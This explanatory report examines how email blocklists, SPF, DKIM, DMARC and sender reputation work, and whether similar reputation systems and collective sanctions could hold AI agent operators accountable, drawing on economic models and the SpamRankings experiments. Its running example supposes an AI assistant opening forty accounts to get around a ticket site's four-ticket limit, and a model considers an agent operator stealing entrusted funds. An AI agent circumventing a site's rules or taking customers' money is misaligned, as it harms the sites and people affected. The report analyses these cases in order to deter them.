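# Using Email-Style Reputation and Blocklists to Hold AI Agent Operators Accountable

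## How email blocklists and sender reputation work

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, placing orders and writing to strangers. When an agent misbehaves on a website, the site's owner can usually see the network address the traffic came from, and sometimes a domain name, but not the person responsible. Organisations that receive email have had the same problem since the 1990s. They judge a message partly by the past behaviour of the network address and domain that sent it, and they share lists of bad senders and refuse their mail. Whether the same method could hold the people who run AI agents accountable depends on how well it has worked for email, whom it has hurt, how easily senders have evaded it and who ends up controlling the lists.

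Several parties are involved when an agent acts. For example, a woman might ask an online assistant to buy her concert tickets, and the assistant might open forty accounts on the ticket site to get around a limit of four tickets per customer. She is the *user*. The company that offers the assistant is the *operator*, which means anyone who runs an agent or offers one as a service. The laboratory that trained the language model is the *developer*, and the cloud company whose servers and network addresses the assistant uses is the *host*. The assistant is also an *intermediary*, because thousands of other people use it and the ticket site cannot distinguish her requests from theirs. If she ran her own agent on a rented server, she would be both user and operator, and there would be no intermediary.

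Most of these roles have close counterparts in email. For example, a shop often sends its newsletter through a specialised sending company. That company is an intermediary in the same sense, because its servers send mail for many shops.

### One message, from connection to verdict

To deliver an email, the sending server connects to the recipient's mail server, gives its name and a return address for error reports, and hands over the message. The sender can fill in nearly all of this however it likes. Basic email lets any machine use any domain name (Kitterman, 2014, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*). The sending server's numerical internet address (IP address) is much harder to fake, because the two machines could not exchange replies if it were false. The first blocklists therefore recorded IP addresses.

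Email blocklists go back to 1997, when two engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started keeping a list of IP addresses that had sent them spam. They first sent the list to routers, which dropped all traffic from those addresses. Many network managers wanted to block only the email, so Rand and Vixie began distributing the list through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers normally use to turn a name such as example.com into an IP address. A blocklist distributed this way is called a *DNSBL*. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes this history and the technical format that grew from it.

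The trick is to phrase the question "is this address on the list?" as an ordinary directory lookup. Say the newsletter arrives from 192.0.2.99, and the reader's mail server uses a list published under the domain bad.example.com. The server then does the following:

1. It reverses the four numbers of the address, which gives 99.2.0.192.
2. It puts the list's domain on the end, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
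3. It asks the DNS for the address that belongs to this name. If the name does not exist, 192.0.2.99 is not on the list. If an answer comes back, it is.
4. It may also ask for a text record under the same name, which holds the reason for the listing and often a link to a page with more detail.

The answer in the third step is usually 127.0.0.2, and by convention it always begins with 127. Addresses that begin with 127 point a computer back to itself, so the answer serves only as a code. Domain names run from the specific to the general and IP addresses run the other way, so the first step reverses the IP address to match. A single wildcard entry, \*.2.0.192.bad.example.com, can then cover all 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2.

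Keepers of combined lists can use different codes for different reasons, such as one for a server that relays strangers' mail and another for a machine infected with malware. According to Levine, most mail servers ignore the difference and treat any answer as "listed". The separate codes may therefore have no effect on what happens to the mail.

The receiving server decides how to use the lists. In one common arrangement, it checks several lists in order and stops at the first one that contains the sender's address. It refuses the connection if that list is a blocklist and accepts it if it is a list of approved senders. It also accepts an address that is on no list, which is the usual case for legitimate mail. In another arrangement, each listing adds points to a spam score that also reflects other evidence. The message then goes to the inbox, goes to the spam folder or is returned to the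 sender. A refused sender gets an error code. Gmail uses 550 5.7.1 when the sending address is on a list of suspended addresses, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines*. If the message goes to the spam folder, the reader will probably never see it, but the sender can't tell this from the exchange because the receiving server has accepted the message.

In *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, Lewis and Sergeant (2012) describe a listing as an opinion published by the list's operator. They argue that a list blocks mail only when administrators choose to use it, and that those administrators are responsible for the result. They knew of more than 700 public lists at the time, with very different standards. They would even allow operators to list people who had insulted them, as long as the published criteria disclosed this.

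This division of responsibility is less clear in practice than in theory. An administrator who adopts a list gives strangers partial control of the server, as both documents acknowledge, and few administrators will check each listing before mail bounces. When many receivers independently choose to follow the same list, they all reject the same senders, and for those senders the result is hard to distinguish from a ban.

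### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

An IP address is an awkward basis for a sender's reputation because it belongs to the host, can soon pass to a new customer, and may be shared by hundreds of senders. Domain names last longer, so Kitterman expects a domain's reputation to be more accurate than an address's. This argument rests on how the system is designed rather than on measurements, but it is sensible, since a shop that moves to a new host keeps its domain and leaves its old address behind. Forgery used to make domain reputation unreliable. Anyone could write any domain into a message, so a receiver that blamed the domain would often have blamed the victim. Three standards now address this problem.

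**SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a DNS record listing the servers allowed to send mail under that domain. The receiver looks up the record for the domain in the return address and checks whether it lists the connecting server's IP address. A pass shows that the server had permission to use that domain in the return address. However, readers seldom see the return address, and SPF does not check the "From" line that they do see.

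With **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server computes a digital fingerprint of the message's body and selected header lines, signs it with a private key, and attaches the signature, a domain name and the name of the key. The receiver fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the signed parts did not change in transit and that the signing domain claims "some responsibility" for the message (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*). The signer can be the author, the author's employer, a relay along the route or a sending company, and the standard states that a signature is not strong proof of who wrote the text.

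**DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) links SPF and DKIM to the visible "From" line. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, issued the current version on 20 May 2026 and moved it onto its formal standards track (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM *and* the domain that passed matches the domain in the "From" line. The strict setting requires the two domains to be identical, while the relaxed setting only requires them to belong to the same organisation's domain, as news.shop.example and shop.example do.

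In the newsletter example, if the sending company uses its own domain for both the return address and the signature, SPF and DKIM may both pass, but DMARC fails because that domain doesn't match the one in the "From" line, which is the shop's. The shop usually fixes this by publishing a key that lets the sending company sign as shop.example. The shop can also use its DMARC record to ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails. Receivers can ignore this request, and many treat the DMARC result as one input among several.

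A spammer who registers a new domain and sets up its records correctly will pass all three tests, because none of them assesses conduct. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) states explicitly that a pass carries no judgement on the message or the domain's owner. A pass shows that the owner authorised the use of the domain name, so the receiver can safely count the message towards that name's reputation. Mail that fails should not affect that reputation, since someone else may have forged it. DMARC also does not protect against lookalike domains or a false personal name in front of a genuine address.

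Even a valid signature can mislead receivers about who is behind a message. Crocker and colleagues describe an attack in which a spammer sends one message through a respected mail provider, obtains the provider's signature, and then re-sends the signed copy to many people. Every copy passes verification, so the spam benefits from the provider's good reputation. The provider might want to disown the spammer by withdrawing the key, but if the same key signs many other users' mail, withdrawing it hurts them all. The signature can include an identifier for the user on whose behalf the domain signed, but the standard lets the domain's owner decide what the identifier means, so a receiver cannot rely on it to single out one person.

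Signatures are the part of the email system that engineers are now copying most directly for agents. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would have a bot sign its web requests with a key that can be tied to a domain. As with email signatures, an agent service's signature would establish which service sent a request but not which of its users asked for it.

### How a sender's record builds up

*Sender reputation* is a receiver's running estimate of how far to trust a domain or an address, based on its past behaviour. Each large mail provider keeps its own. The most visible ingredient is complaints, which readers make by marking a message as spam. Google tells senders in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* to keep the rate of user-reported spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. The strictest rules apply to bulk senders, those that send close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail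 accounts within 24 hours. At 5,000 messages a day, 0.1% is about five complaints and 0.3% is about fifteen.

Delivery worsens gradually as a bulk sender's spam complaint rate rises. A sender above 0.1% already reaches fewer inboxes, and the effect is greater from 0.3% upwards. A bulk sender above 0.3% also loses access to what Google calls mitigation, its help with delivery problems, and regains it only after seven consecutive days below that rate. Google may temporarily or permanently refuse mail without proper SPF and DKIM, and it has been increasing such refusals since November 2025. It thus acts more abruptly against senders it cannot identify than against identifiable senders whose readers complain.

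Other signals come from the sender's mailing list. Plemel (2026), in *Email compliance & reputation*, writing for Spamhaus, an organisation that keeps several widely used blocklists, names three:

- Bounces, the errors that come back from addresses that no longer exist, suggest an old or purchased list.
- Readers who never open a sender's mail suggest that they do not want it.
- Spam traps are addresses that belong to no real reader and exist to catch senders who mail people without permission. A hit on one does more damage than most other signals, by Plemel's account.

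Plemel's description is a practitioner's and gives no figures, and Google's guidelines do not give a formula for combining complaints with other signals. Senders know the complaint thresholds and whether each signal helps or hurts them, but not how much each signal counts.

Sudden changes in sending volume matter as much as the volume itself. Google advises senders to start with small numbers of messages to readers who want them and to build up slowly. A sender with no history of large mailings who suddenly doubles the volume risks a limit on its sending rate or a fall in reputation. Google also enforces its rules on a faster timetable for "new" domains, which it defines as those that have not sent more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts since the start of 2024. A domain registered fifteen years ago and never used for mass mailing would count as new. Google therefore rewards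 a record of sending, which a spammer cannot get by buying an old domain and leaving it idle.

Google counts all mail sent under a primary domain as coming from one sender. In its example, 2,500 messages from solarmora.com and 2,500 from promotions.solarmora.com make the domain a bulk sender because they total 5,000. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* also combine data from subdomains into a single compliance status for the whole domain, so a sender cannot hide a bad record by splitting its mail across subdomains. Once a domain meets the definition of a bulk sender, even for a single day, the classification is permanent.

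IP addresses have reputations separate from those of domains. Google warns that any one sender's activity on a shared address affects the reputation of all the others. Two reputations therefore affect each newsletter that the shop mails through a sending company. One belongs to the shop's own domain, shop.example. The other belongs to the sending company's address, and the company's other customers can damage it.

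### What a sanction can fall on

A receiver that decides to act against unwanted mail can target units of very different sizes. The table lists them roughly from narrowest to widest, though a large company's domain may cover more people than a small host does.

| Unit | What the receiver or provider acts on | Who else feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | One email, for its content, its links or a failed check | Nobody |
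| Account | One customer's login at a mail provider | Usually nobody |
| Address | One IP address | Everyone who sends through that address |
| Domain | A name in the "From" line, the signature or a link | Everyone who sends under that name |
| Address range | A block of neighbouring addresses, often 256 or more | Other customers with addresses in the block |
| Host | All the addresses of one hosting or sending company | All of its customers |
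| Autonomous system | A whole network under one administration, such as an internet provider | Everyone on that network |

Most of these penalties, from the address downwards, can become a *collective sanction*, which penalises a whole group for what some of its members did. The harm to people who did not commit the abuse is called *collateral damage*, a phrase Lewis and Sergeant find emotionally loaded. In their view, a blocklist's keeper may list more than the evidence strictly covers, so long as the policy is public and administrators can decide whether they want a list that aggressive. This defence applies to the administrator who chooses the list, but an innocent neighbour whose mail bounces made no such choice and may never have heard of the list.

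Acting against a spammer's account would target the offender most precisely, but the receiver normally can't do this because the account is held with the company that sends the email. Google therefore tells companies that send email for clients that they are responsible for those clients' practices. It says they should publish an address for abuse reports and immediately remove any client who sends spam. When a client sends spam, the receiver lowers the sending company's reputation, and the company drops the spammer to protect its other customers.

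Much the same chain would have to work for agents. The ticket site in the invented case can cancel the orders and close the forty accounts. Blocking the assistant's address or domain also shuts out every other user of the assistant, and blocking the cloud company's address range shuts out businesses that have nothing to do with agents. Either block affects the woman who wanted the tickets no more than anyone else, unless the operator responds by finding and closing her account.

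One reason blocklist operators block a whole range of IP addresses is to stop abuse they expect from the rest of the range. Lewis and Sergeant describe lists that do this when abuse from a few addresses suggests that the same party controls the others, or soon will. If operators blocked only the address already caught sending spam, a spammer who rented fifty neighbouring addresses could continue from the other forty-nine.

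The other reason is leverage over a host that will not act. A contributor to the mailing list of the North American network operators' group, NANOG (2025), describes the replies that blocklist keepers often hear. Everyone listed says the listing is a mistake, and some hosts say "we have no control over the customer", though the customer pays them. A keeper can respond with an *escalating listing*, which widens from the spammer's address to the range around it and then to the host's own mail servers. The wider stages deliberately affect the host's paying customers, in the hope that their complaints will get the host to act when the keeper's did not. The same contributor admits that real mistakes do occur and are hard to tell from false claims, and a mistake does more harm the wider the listing has grown.

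Blocklist keepers have also used listings to put pressure on organisations that sent no spam. In 2007 Spamhaus asked the Austrian domain registry to suspend domains that criminals were using to steal bank customers' passwords. The registry refused, saying that suspension would break Austrian law. Spamhaus then put the registry's mail server on its blocklist for several days, which disrupted the registry's email. The domains were eventually removed by their DNS providers, not the registry, so the case is poor evidence that the listing worked.

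Spamhaus also publishes a list, meant for routers and firewalls, of address blocks and entire autonomous systems that it believes criminals have stolen or wholly control. The list leaves out ranges that an ordinary internet provider has sublet to spammers. If Spamhaus judges correctly, blocking one of these networks harms fewer innocent users than blocking a single busy shared address.

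## What theory says about punishing a shared name

Blocking a domain or host hurts its owner only if it is expensive to replace. Blocking stops an abuser using it only if the owner can find that person and has a reason to act. Economists have studied the cost of replacing a name in models of reputation. The theory of group liability, which draws on examples much older than email, addresses whether an owner can and will control an abuser.

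### Free names make newcomers suspect

Economists call it *whitewashing* when someone drops a name with a bad record and starts again under a new one. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick worked out how much cooperation can survive when whitewashing costs nothing.

In the model, members of a large community meet in random pairs each round, and each member either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, some members leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up each name's full history.

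When names are permanent, a mild rule keeps nearly everyone honest. Members cheat anyone who broke the rule in the last round and cooperate with everyone else. Cheating raises a member's payoff by 1 now but lowers it by 2 in the next round. When members can freely change names, this rule fails because a cheat can return as a newcomer, whom everybody trusts. The members could instead threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single act of cheating. That would work among perfect players, but one troll or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

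A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established members cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to put up with it. A new name then puts its owner at a disadvantage even though registration is free. If a tenth of the members leave after each round, Friedman and Resnick's formulas imply that established members need to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers, and that the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would have produced. Only members who stay can recover some of their dues from later newcomers.

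Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better than distrusting newcomers in a large community whose members sometimes make mistakes. Members will cheat unless an established name is worth noticeably more than a new one. Since nobody can distinguish a returning cheat from a real newcomer, the community can create that difference only by treating newcomers worse in general.

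Google's advice that new senders start with small mailings is a form of dues. Friedman and Resnick find slow starts less efficient than dues that pass to established members. When a shop with a new domain has to wait before it can reach all its customers, no other sender gains from the delay. Suspicion also does social harm. Friedman and Resnick quote a newspaper report about an online support group for parents of premature babies, which a girl who said she was 15 had deceived for months. Afterwards, members agreed to give information to prove that they were such parents, and the atmosphere put some newcomers off.

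An entry fee for each name could replace the dues, but no single fee suits both rich and poor members. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a wealthy member minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one does. The fee must then be at least 100 to outweigh the wealthy member's gain of 1 from cheating, but a poor member can expect to gain only about 10 in an entire stay. A registration price high enough to matter to a company with thousands of agents would likewise keep out a student with one. Owners could instead post a deposit that they lose after misconduct, but some authority would have to decide what counts as misconduct.

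They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in each community. A trusted issuer checks who is applying and then signs the identifier without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter inside a sealed envelope through carbon paper. The holder therefore stays anonymous. If a wider community shares these identifiers, a bad record follows its owner further, but others can more easily connect activities that the owner would like to keep separate. Applying this to AI agents would be harder, because many operators are companies and one person can register several companies.

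### When cheating pays

In real markets, a seller with a good name can often take more by cheating because it handles more of other people's money. Friedman and Resnick's game leaves this effect out, but *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes it in a model of an AI agent that sells its services and can abandon its identity. The agent weighs the options in the model, but the reasoning applies to its operator, who in practice usually receives the income and bears the losses.

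Three quantities describe the agent's position:

- The *reputation level*, F, is its average rating on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The *maturity*, M, also from 0 to 1, measures how much evidence supports that rating. A perfect score from three customers attracts less business than the same score from three thousand.
- *Demand*, v(F, M), is the amount of business that customers entrust to the agent. It rises with both F and M, and it is zero if either is zero.

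In each period the operator can stay honest, earn a fee on this business and spend money on quality, which improves later ratings. Or it can make a *one-off deviation*: it takes part of what customers have entrusted to it and starts again from a worse position. It then pays a *reset cost* for getting back into business. It may also lose a *stake*, a deposit in proportion to the business it handles. Rearranging the model's equations gives a simple condition. Cheating pays when

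**G > L + K + S**

where

- G is the one-off gain, after subtracting what the operator would have earned honestly in the same period;
- L is the future income it loses, which equals β × (V_honest − V_cheat), where V is the value of all later income after each choice and β, a number below 1, discounts income that arrives one period later;
- K is the reset cost;
- S is the forfeited stake.

Suppose an agent earns 1,000 a month, its operator has a chance to steal 2,500, and the reset cost and stake are both zero. Ignoring discounting, if theft cuts the agent's income to zero and the income then recovers in a straight line over six months, the operator loses half of six months' earnings, or 3,000, which is more than the theft brings in. If the income recovers in one month, the operator loses only 500 and comes out ahead by stealing. The operator breaks even when recovery takes five months. With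 a one-month recovery, the reset cost and stake together would have to exceed 2,000 to deter the theft.

This example also assumes that someone always catches the thief. If the chance is only 80%, the expected loss with a six-month recovery falls from 3,000 to 2,400, and theft becomes profitable again. A blocklist that often misses abuse therefore needs a heavier penalty to deter the same operator, and heavier penalties do more damage when a listing is wrong.

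A better reputation does not always make an agent's operator more honest, because it raises both the future income at risk and the amount available to steal. When reputations change slowly and there is no stake, the larger effect depends on the fee an honest operator earns, the share of the business a dishonest one can take, and how much later income is worth compared with income now. In the baseline of Gatta and colleagues, an honest operator earns a fee of 6% of the business it handles, and a dishonest one can take 70%. If income one period later is worth 90% as much as income now, the stream of honest fees is worth ten times the current fee, or 60% of the business. That is less than the 70% available to steal, so extra reputation adds more to the value of theft than to the value of honesty. If later income is worth 95% as much, the stream of fees is worth 120% of the business, and extra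 reputation strengthens honesty. Gatta and colleagues chose these figures as illustrations and did not estimate them from a market.

They also compare two consequences of getting caught. The operator either keeps its name and long history but has a lower rating, or has to start again with almost no reputation. In their calculations, cheating is generally profitable in fewer situations when the operator has to start again. This result depends on new names being worth very little, so it doesn't contradict the worry about whitewashing. An operator that can choose between a damaged name and a new one will take whichever is worth more, so a fresh start would be attractive if customers trusted newcomers.

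Stakes can deter an operator whose name is easy to replace. In one set of calculations that valued later income at 90% of present income, Gatta and colleagues raised the stake in steps to 30% of the business handled, which eventually removed every situation in which cheating paid. However, honest operators have to lock up the money too, and in the model a higher stake leads them to spend the same or less on quality. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for an agent with a lot of business, although under the paper's assumptions this never makes an honest operator start cheating.

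Much of the abuse that websites complain about fits this model badly. In the model, the cheat steals from customers, who then go elsewhere. In the ticket example, the victim is the ticket site, and the woman who got forty accounts is a satisfied customer who may recommend the assistant to her friends. The site's complaint reduces the operator's income only if enough sites refuse the assistant that users can no longer do what they want with it. A blocklist for agents would therefore have to cause the loss of income that the model assumes. Gatta and colleagues also leave aside *Sybil identities*, many names that one party secretly controls, which can be used to fake ratings.

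Deterrence has to reach a person or company, since the agent may remember nothing. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a design for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, notes that an agent sanctioned in one round may be unaware of it in the next. Its rules therefore rely on the system to withhold access. They also restrict new agents, which get the minimum voting weight, cannot review others' work and face extra checks on their own. Johnson's simulation of 100 agents under these rules never used the graduated sanctions, so it gives no evidence that they work.

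### Punishing a group to reach one member

Even an operator that values its name may not know or care what each of its users is doing. In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson gave a reason to penalise such an operator, or any other group, for one member's acts. The others may be well placed to identify, watch and control the wrongdoer, and the threat of a penalty gives them a motive to do so, even if the punisher doesn't think the whole group is guilty.

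Punishing a group for one member's wrong is an old idea. *Collective Responsibility* (Miceli, 2013) describes an English rule that required the residents of a village to pursue a robber and, if they failed to identify him, to pay for the victim's loss. Roman law made the head of a household answer for the wrongs of his sons and slaves, but let him choose between paying the damages and handing over the offender. An agent service would be in a similar position if websites agreed to unblock it whenever it removed the abusive user.

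In Miceli's model, the punisher knows that the offender belongs to a group of *n* people. Let *B* be the benefit of punishing the offender and *k* the harm of punishing one innocent person. Punishing everyone yields a net benefit of *B* − (*n* − 1)*k*. Punishing one person after an investigation yields *pB* − (1 − *p*)*k* − *c*, where *p* is the chance of picking the right person and *c* is the cost of the investigation.

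Suppose a ticket site knows that one of an assistant's 200 users is an abuser, and that stopping the abuser is worth 1,000. Blocking the assistant is worthwhile only if it harms each of the 199 innocent users by less than about 5. If the site could instead investigate at a cost of 100 and find the right user 60% of the time, investigating would yield about 500 on average after that cost. Blocking everyone would then be better only if the harm per innocent user were below about 2.5.

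The threat of a block is more attractive if it persuades the operator to act. If there is a 90% chance that the operator will identify the abuser to avoid the block, the expected harm to innocent users falls by 90%. Threatening to block the assistant would then do more good than harm as long as a block would harm each innocent user by less than about 50. The case for collective sanctions therefore depends mostly on how likely the operator is to identify the abuser. In an earlier model, Miceli and Kathleen Segerson found that individual punishment is better for deterrence, while either individual or collective punishment may be better for retribution.

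In Miceli's model, group punishment is always the better choice if harm to the innocent is ignored. A website that blocks an assistant loses some welcome visitors, but the assistant's users bear most of the harm, so the site may block far more readily than it would if it had to compensate them. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) criticises the small legal literature on collective liability for focusing on its benefits and, with a few exceptions, ignoring its drawbacks and side effects.

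Miceli expects group punishment to work best in groups of moderate size that do not last long enough to develop much loyalty. This is because the offender can hide in a large group, where each member will leave the search to the others, while members of a small group may protect a friend.

This theory fits a host's customers poorly if they are supposed to police each other. They are mostly strangers, and a florist whose mail bounces cannot find the spammer on a neighbouring address. The florist can only complain to the host or leave, but the host knows who rents each address and can close the spammer's account. Holding the host responsible resembles holding an employer liable for an employee, which Levinson treated as a special case of collective sanctions. An AI assistant's users are in the florist's position, and its operator is in the host's.

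An operator may be better able than its host to identify an abuser, because it can record what each user asked for and what the agent did, while the host may see little more than a rented server and its traffic. If so, Levinson's argument supports sanctioning the operator first, and the host only if the operator cannot be reached or will not act.

### How group punishment can backfire

Members of a group can also use their influence over each other against the punisher. In 1990 the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn published a formal theory of the norms that develop within groups under collective sanctions. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006) uses a computer model to show that peer pressure can either support or undermine a central authority's incentives, depending on how large the incentives are, how much members compete for them and how strongly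 members influence each other. Under some conditions the incentives produce norms that discourage people from contributing to the common good.

Collective punishment also risks creating shared resentment. *Are Collective Punishment Policies Doomed to Backfire* (2025) argues from three cases, including Western sanctions on Russia, that punishing all members of a group tends to strengthen their common identity. Miceli describes a similar "us versus them" attitude among gang members, which can make a community less willing to help the police. These examples involve nations and close communities, whereas customers of the same cloud company seldom feel that they belong together. A blocklist is therefore more likely to make them angry at whoever runs it than to make them side with the spammer.

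A more likely problem is that the threat discourages hosts and operators from looking for abuse. Miceli cites work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen on companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Such a company may avoid investigating because it would have to pay for any offences it uncovered. An operator that searched its own records for abuse would run the same risk if websites used its findings against it.

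Very harsh penalties can have a similar effect. Hamdani and Klement (2009), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, consider firms that can reduce misconduct but not eliminate it. If a single offence could destroy the firm despite its precautions, extra precautions may protect it too little to be worth their cost. This matters for any large agent service, because some abuse is practically certain among a million users. A blocklist that punished every incident equally would give the service little reason to reduce incidents.

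### The host's choice

Suppose an abusive customer pays a host 500 a month, and a listing would cost the host 2,000 that month in lost business from honest customers. If expelling the customer would remove the risk of a listing, the host is better off doing so when the chance of a listing exceeds 500/2,000, or 25%. The expected loss from keeping the customer is 200 at a 10% chance and 800 at a 40% chance, compared with the 500 the customer pays.

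In practice, expelling one customer may not remove the risk of a listing, because another may also be sending spam. If careful policing costs the host 500 a month and reduces the chance of a listing from 95% to 85%, it prevents an average of only 200 in losses. This is a small example of the problem Hamdani and Klement describe. The host would have a better reason to police its customers if the blocklist's keeper shortened or narrowed a listing when the host acted quickly.

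The 2,000 is the host's loss, which can differ greatly from the harm to its customers. A listing might do 10,000 worth of damage to the customers' businesses, but if moving to another host is difficult and most of them stay, the host might lose only 400 and keep the spammer. Collateral damage puts pressure on a host only when customers leave, withhold payment or take up enough of its staff's time, so customers who cannot leave exert the least pressure even though they suffer the most.

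The host also has to believe the threat. Miceli, following the legal scholar Saul Levmore, notes that an offender may ignore a threat to punish many innocent people if society would be unwilling to carry it out. A small hosting company can expect receivers to refuse its mail, but they would probably hesitate to block a very large cloud company because they would lose a lot of traffic they want. By this reasoning, the same amount of abuse is more likely to bring a wide block on a small host, which gives it more reason to expel abusers.

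The calculation is different for a host that earns most of its revenue from abusive customers. Suppose ten abusers pay it a total of 5,000 a month and its honest customers pay 1,000. Even if a listing were certain and drove away every honest customer, the host would lose 1,000 a month, compared with 5,000 if it expelled the abusers, so the threat of losing honest customers gives the blocklist's keeper no leverage. Some hosts do cater to abusers deliberately. A listing can still hurt such a host if it also makes the service useless to the abusers. Spammers will leave once most receivers refuse the host's mail, but customers who use its servers for other purposes may stay.

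Agent services could divide in the same way. A general assistant has many honest users, and it would lose them if airlines, shops and banks turned it away. A service that people buy specifically to get around purchase limits has few honest users to lose, so that threat would do little to deter it, and websites would have to stop it from working.

### Should a new agent inherit a record?

Some agents may have no operator anyone can find. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship. Shipowners can be far away or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. For this to work, the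 agent must be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences.

The comparison also shows that an address by itself doesn't give an owner much to lose. A ship is expensive, so losing it hurts even an owner who stays hidden, but a copy of an agent's software may cost almost nothing to replace. In the terms of Gatta's model, a ship is a large stake, while an agent with no money and a free name has no stake and little reset cost.

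One way to make it harder for operators to escape a bad record is to let every new agent inherit the record of whoever created it. Google does something similar for email when it counts mail from all subdomains towards one primary domain. Without inheritance, an operator could launch an agent for a single abusive job, retire it and launch another with a clean record. Inheritance would also give an operator with a good record something to lose each time it launched an agent.

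One objection to inheritance is that it penalises honest newcomers. A first-time operator has no good record to pass on, while an established company can give each new product a head start. Inheritance can also penalise the wrong party, since a new owner may buy a company after the people responsible for its abuse have left. If "creator" meant the developer of the language model, thousands of unrelated operators would share one record, and each would suffer for what the others did. Attaching the record to the operator avoids this last problem.

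However, inheritance could also help honest newcomers by making them easier to recognise. Suppose 100 apparently new operators arrive at a website, of whom 90 are honest and 10 are returning abusers. Each abuser would do 900 units of harm if the site trusted it, and restrictions would do 50 units of harm to each honest operator. Restricting everyone would do 4,500 units of harm to the honest operators but prevent 9,000, so it is worthwhile even though nine in ten are innocent. If inherited records exposed eight of the abusers, restricting the remaining 92 operators would still do 4,500 units of harm but prevent only 1,800, so the site could trust them instead.

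This benefit depends on the site being able to connect a new agent with its operator's past. If an operator can register a new company as easily as a new domain, it can escape the old company's record too, and sites would again have to trust honest newcomers less until they built a good record.

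## Experiments on public listing and group punishment

A series of experiments on spam comes closest to directly testing whether reputation disciplines network owners. Andrew Whinston, a business professor at the University of Texas at Austin, ran them with a changing group of colleagues between 2011 and 2017. They published how much spam came from particular organisations' networks, then measured whether those organisations sent less. Publicity was the only penalty, and the researchers did not block any mail. Many of the organisations did not know they were sending spam.

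### Naming the ten worst networks in a country

In May 2011 the group opened SpamRankings.net, a website that named the ten networks in a country that sent the most spam each month. Each network was an autonomous system, so a hospital or university with its own network could appear beside an internet provider. The worst American network in the site's health care ranking belonged to the hospital group Cedars-Sinai, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Ranking Seeks to Protect Internet Users from Data Theft* (2011). The project's founders hoped that shame would push the worst-ranked organisations to improve and that those with good rankings would brag about them.

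*Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the site worked. The researchers published rankings for the United States from May 2011, for Canada from June, and for Belgium and Turkey from July. They collected the same data on Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran but did not publish it. They paired each ranked country with an unranked one that had a roughly similar population and amount of spam. They followed 1,718 networks until January 2012, using a blocklist's counts of the spam messages each address sent. The study was a quasi-experiment because the researchers did not choose the ranked countries at random, but picked places where they had the connections to get the site noticed.

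They estimated that publication reduced spam by about 17,800 observed messages per network per month, or 15.9% of the roughly 112,000 a month that the average network in the ranked countries had sent before.

A medical centre's security chief described how this happened. When the centre came first in the ranking, its staff found that one user's account had sent thousands of spam messages, and they asked her to change her password. The spam stopped immediately. The next month they found another user who had given away her login details, and dealt with her account the same way. This is what the theory of collective sanctions predicts, and it cost the centre almost nothing.

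The 16% figure is much less solid than the anecdote. From the start, networks in the ranked countries sent about half as much spam on average as the other group and had more than five times as many IP addresses. Adjusting for these two differences shrank the estimated effect from about 103,000 messages to 17,800, and adjusting for others could have changed it further. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a logarithmic scale, their estimate corresponded to a fall of about 94%. They took this as confirmation, but getting both 16% and 94% from the same data is a reason to distrust the size of both estimates.

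Timing is a bigger problem, because spam was already falling steeply just before the rankings began. Worldwide spam fell by about a third after Microsoft and several partners shut down Rustock, the largest known network of hijacked computers, in March 2011. The table uses Tang and colleagues' country totals to compare the average month after publication began with two baselines, their whole "before" period and April 2011 alone. The later period starts in May for the United States, in June for Canada and in July for all the other countries, ranked or not, so the periods in the first two rows do not quite match.

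| Ranked country | Fall from whole earlier period | Fall from April | Unranked partner | Fall from whole earlier period | Fall from April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | 42% | Indonesia | 50% | 51% |
| Canada | 49% | 10% | Malaysia | 42% | 45% |
| Belgium | 56% | 56% | Netherlands | 71% | 67% |
| Turkey | 45% | 45% | Iran | 20% | 36% |

The ranked country did better in three of the four pairs when change is measured from the average of March and April, but Turkey was the only ranked country that did better when it is measured from April alone. The US figure changes so much because US networks sent an average of 105 million observed spam messages a month over March and April, but only 57 million in April. Tang and colleagues also used the March and April average to adjust for each network's earlier spam, so some of the effect they credited to the rankings may just be the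 end of an unusually bad March.

These totals don't show that the rankings failed, either, because a few large networks dominate the totals. In Indonesia, a single network sent 83% of the country's spam in an average month. With only four pairs of countries, one unusual country can also decide the result, and tracking more networks within the same countries does little to fix that.

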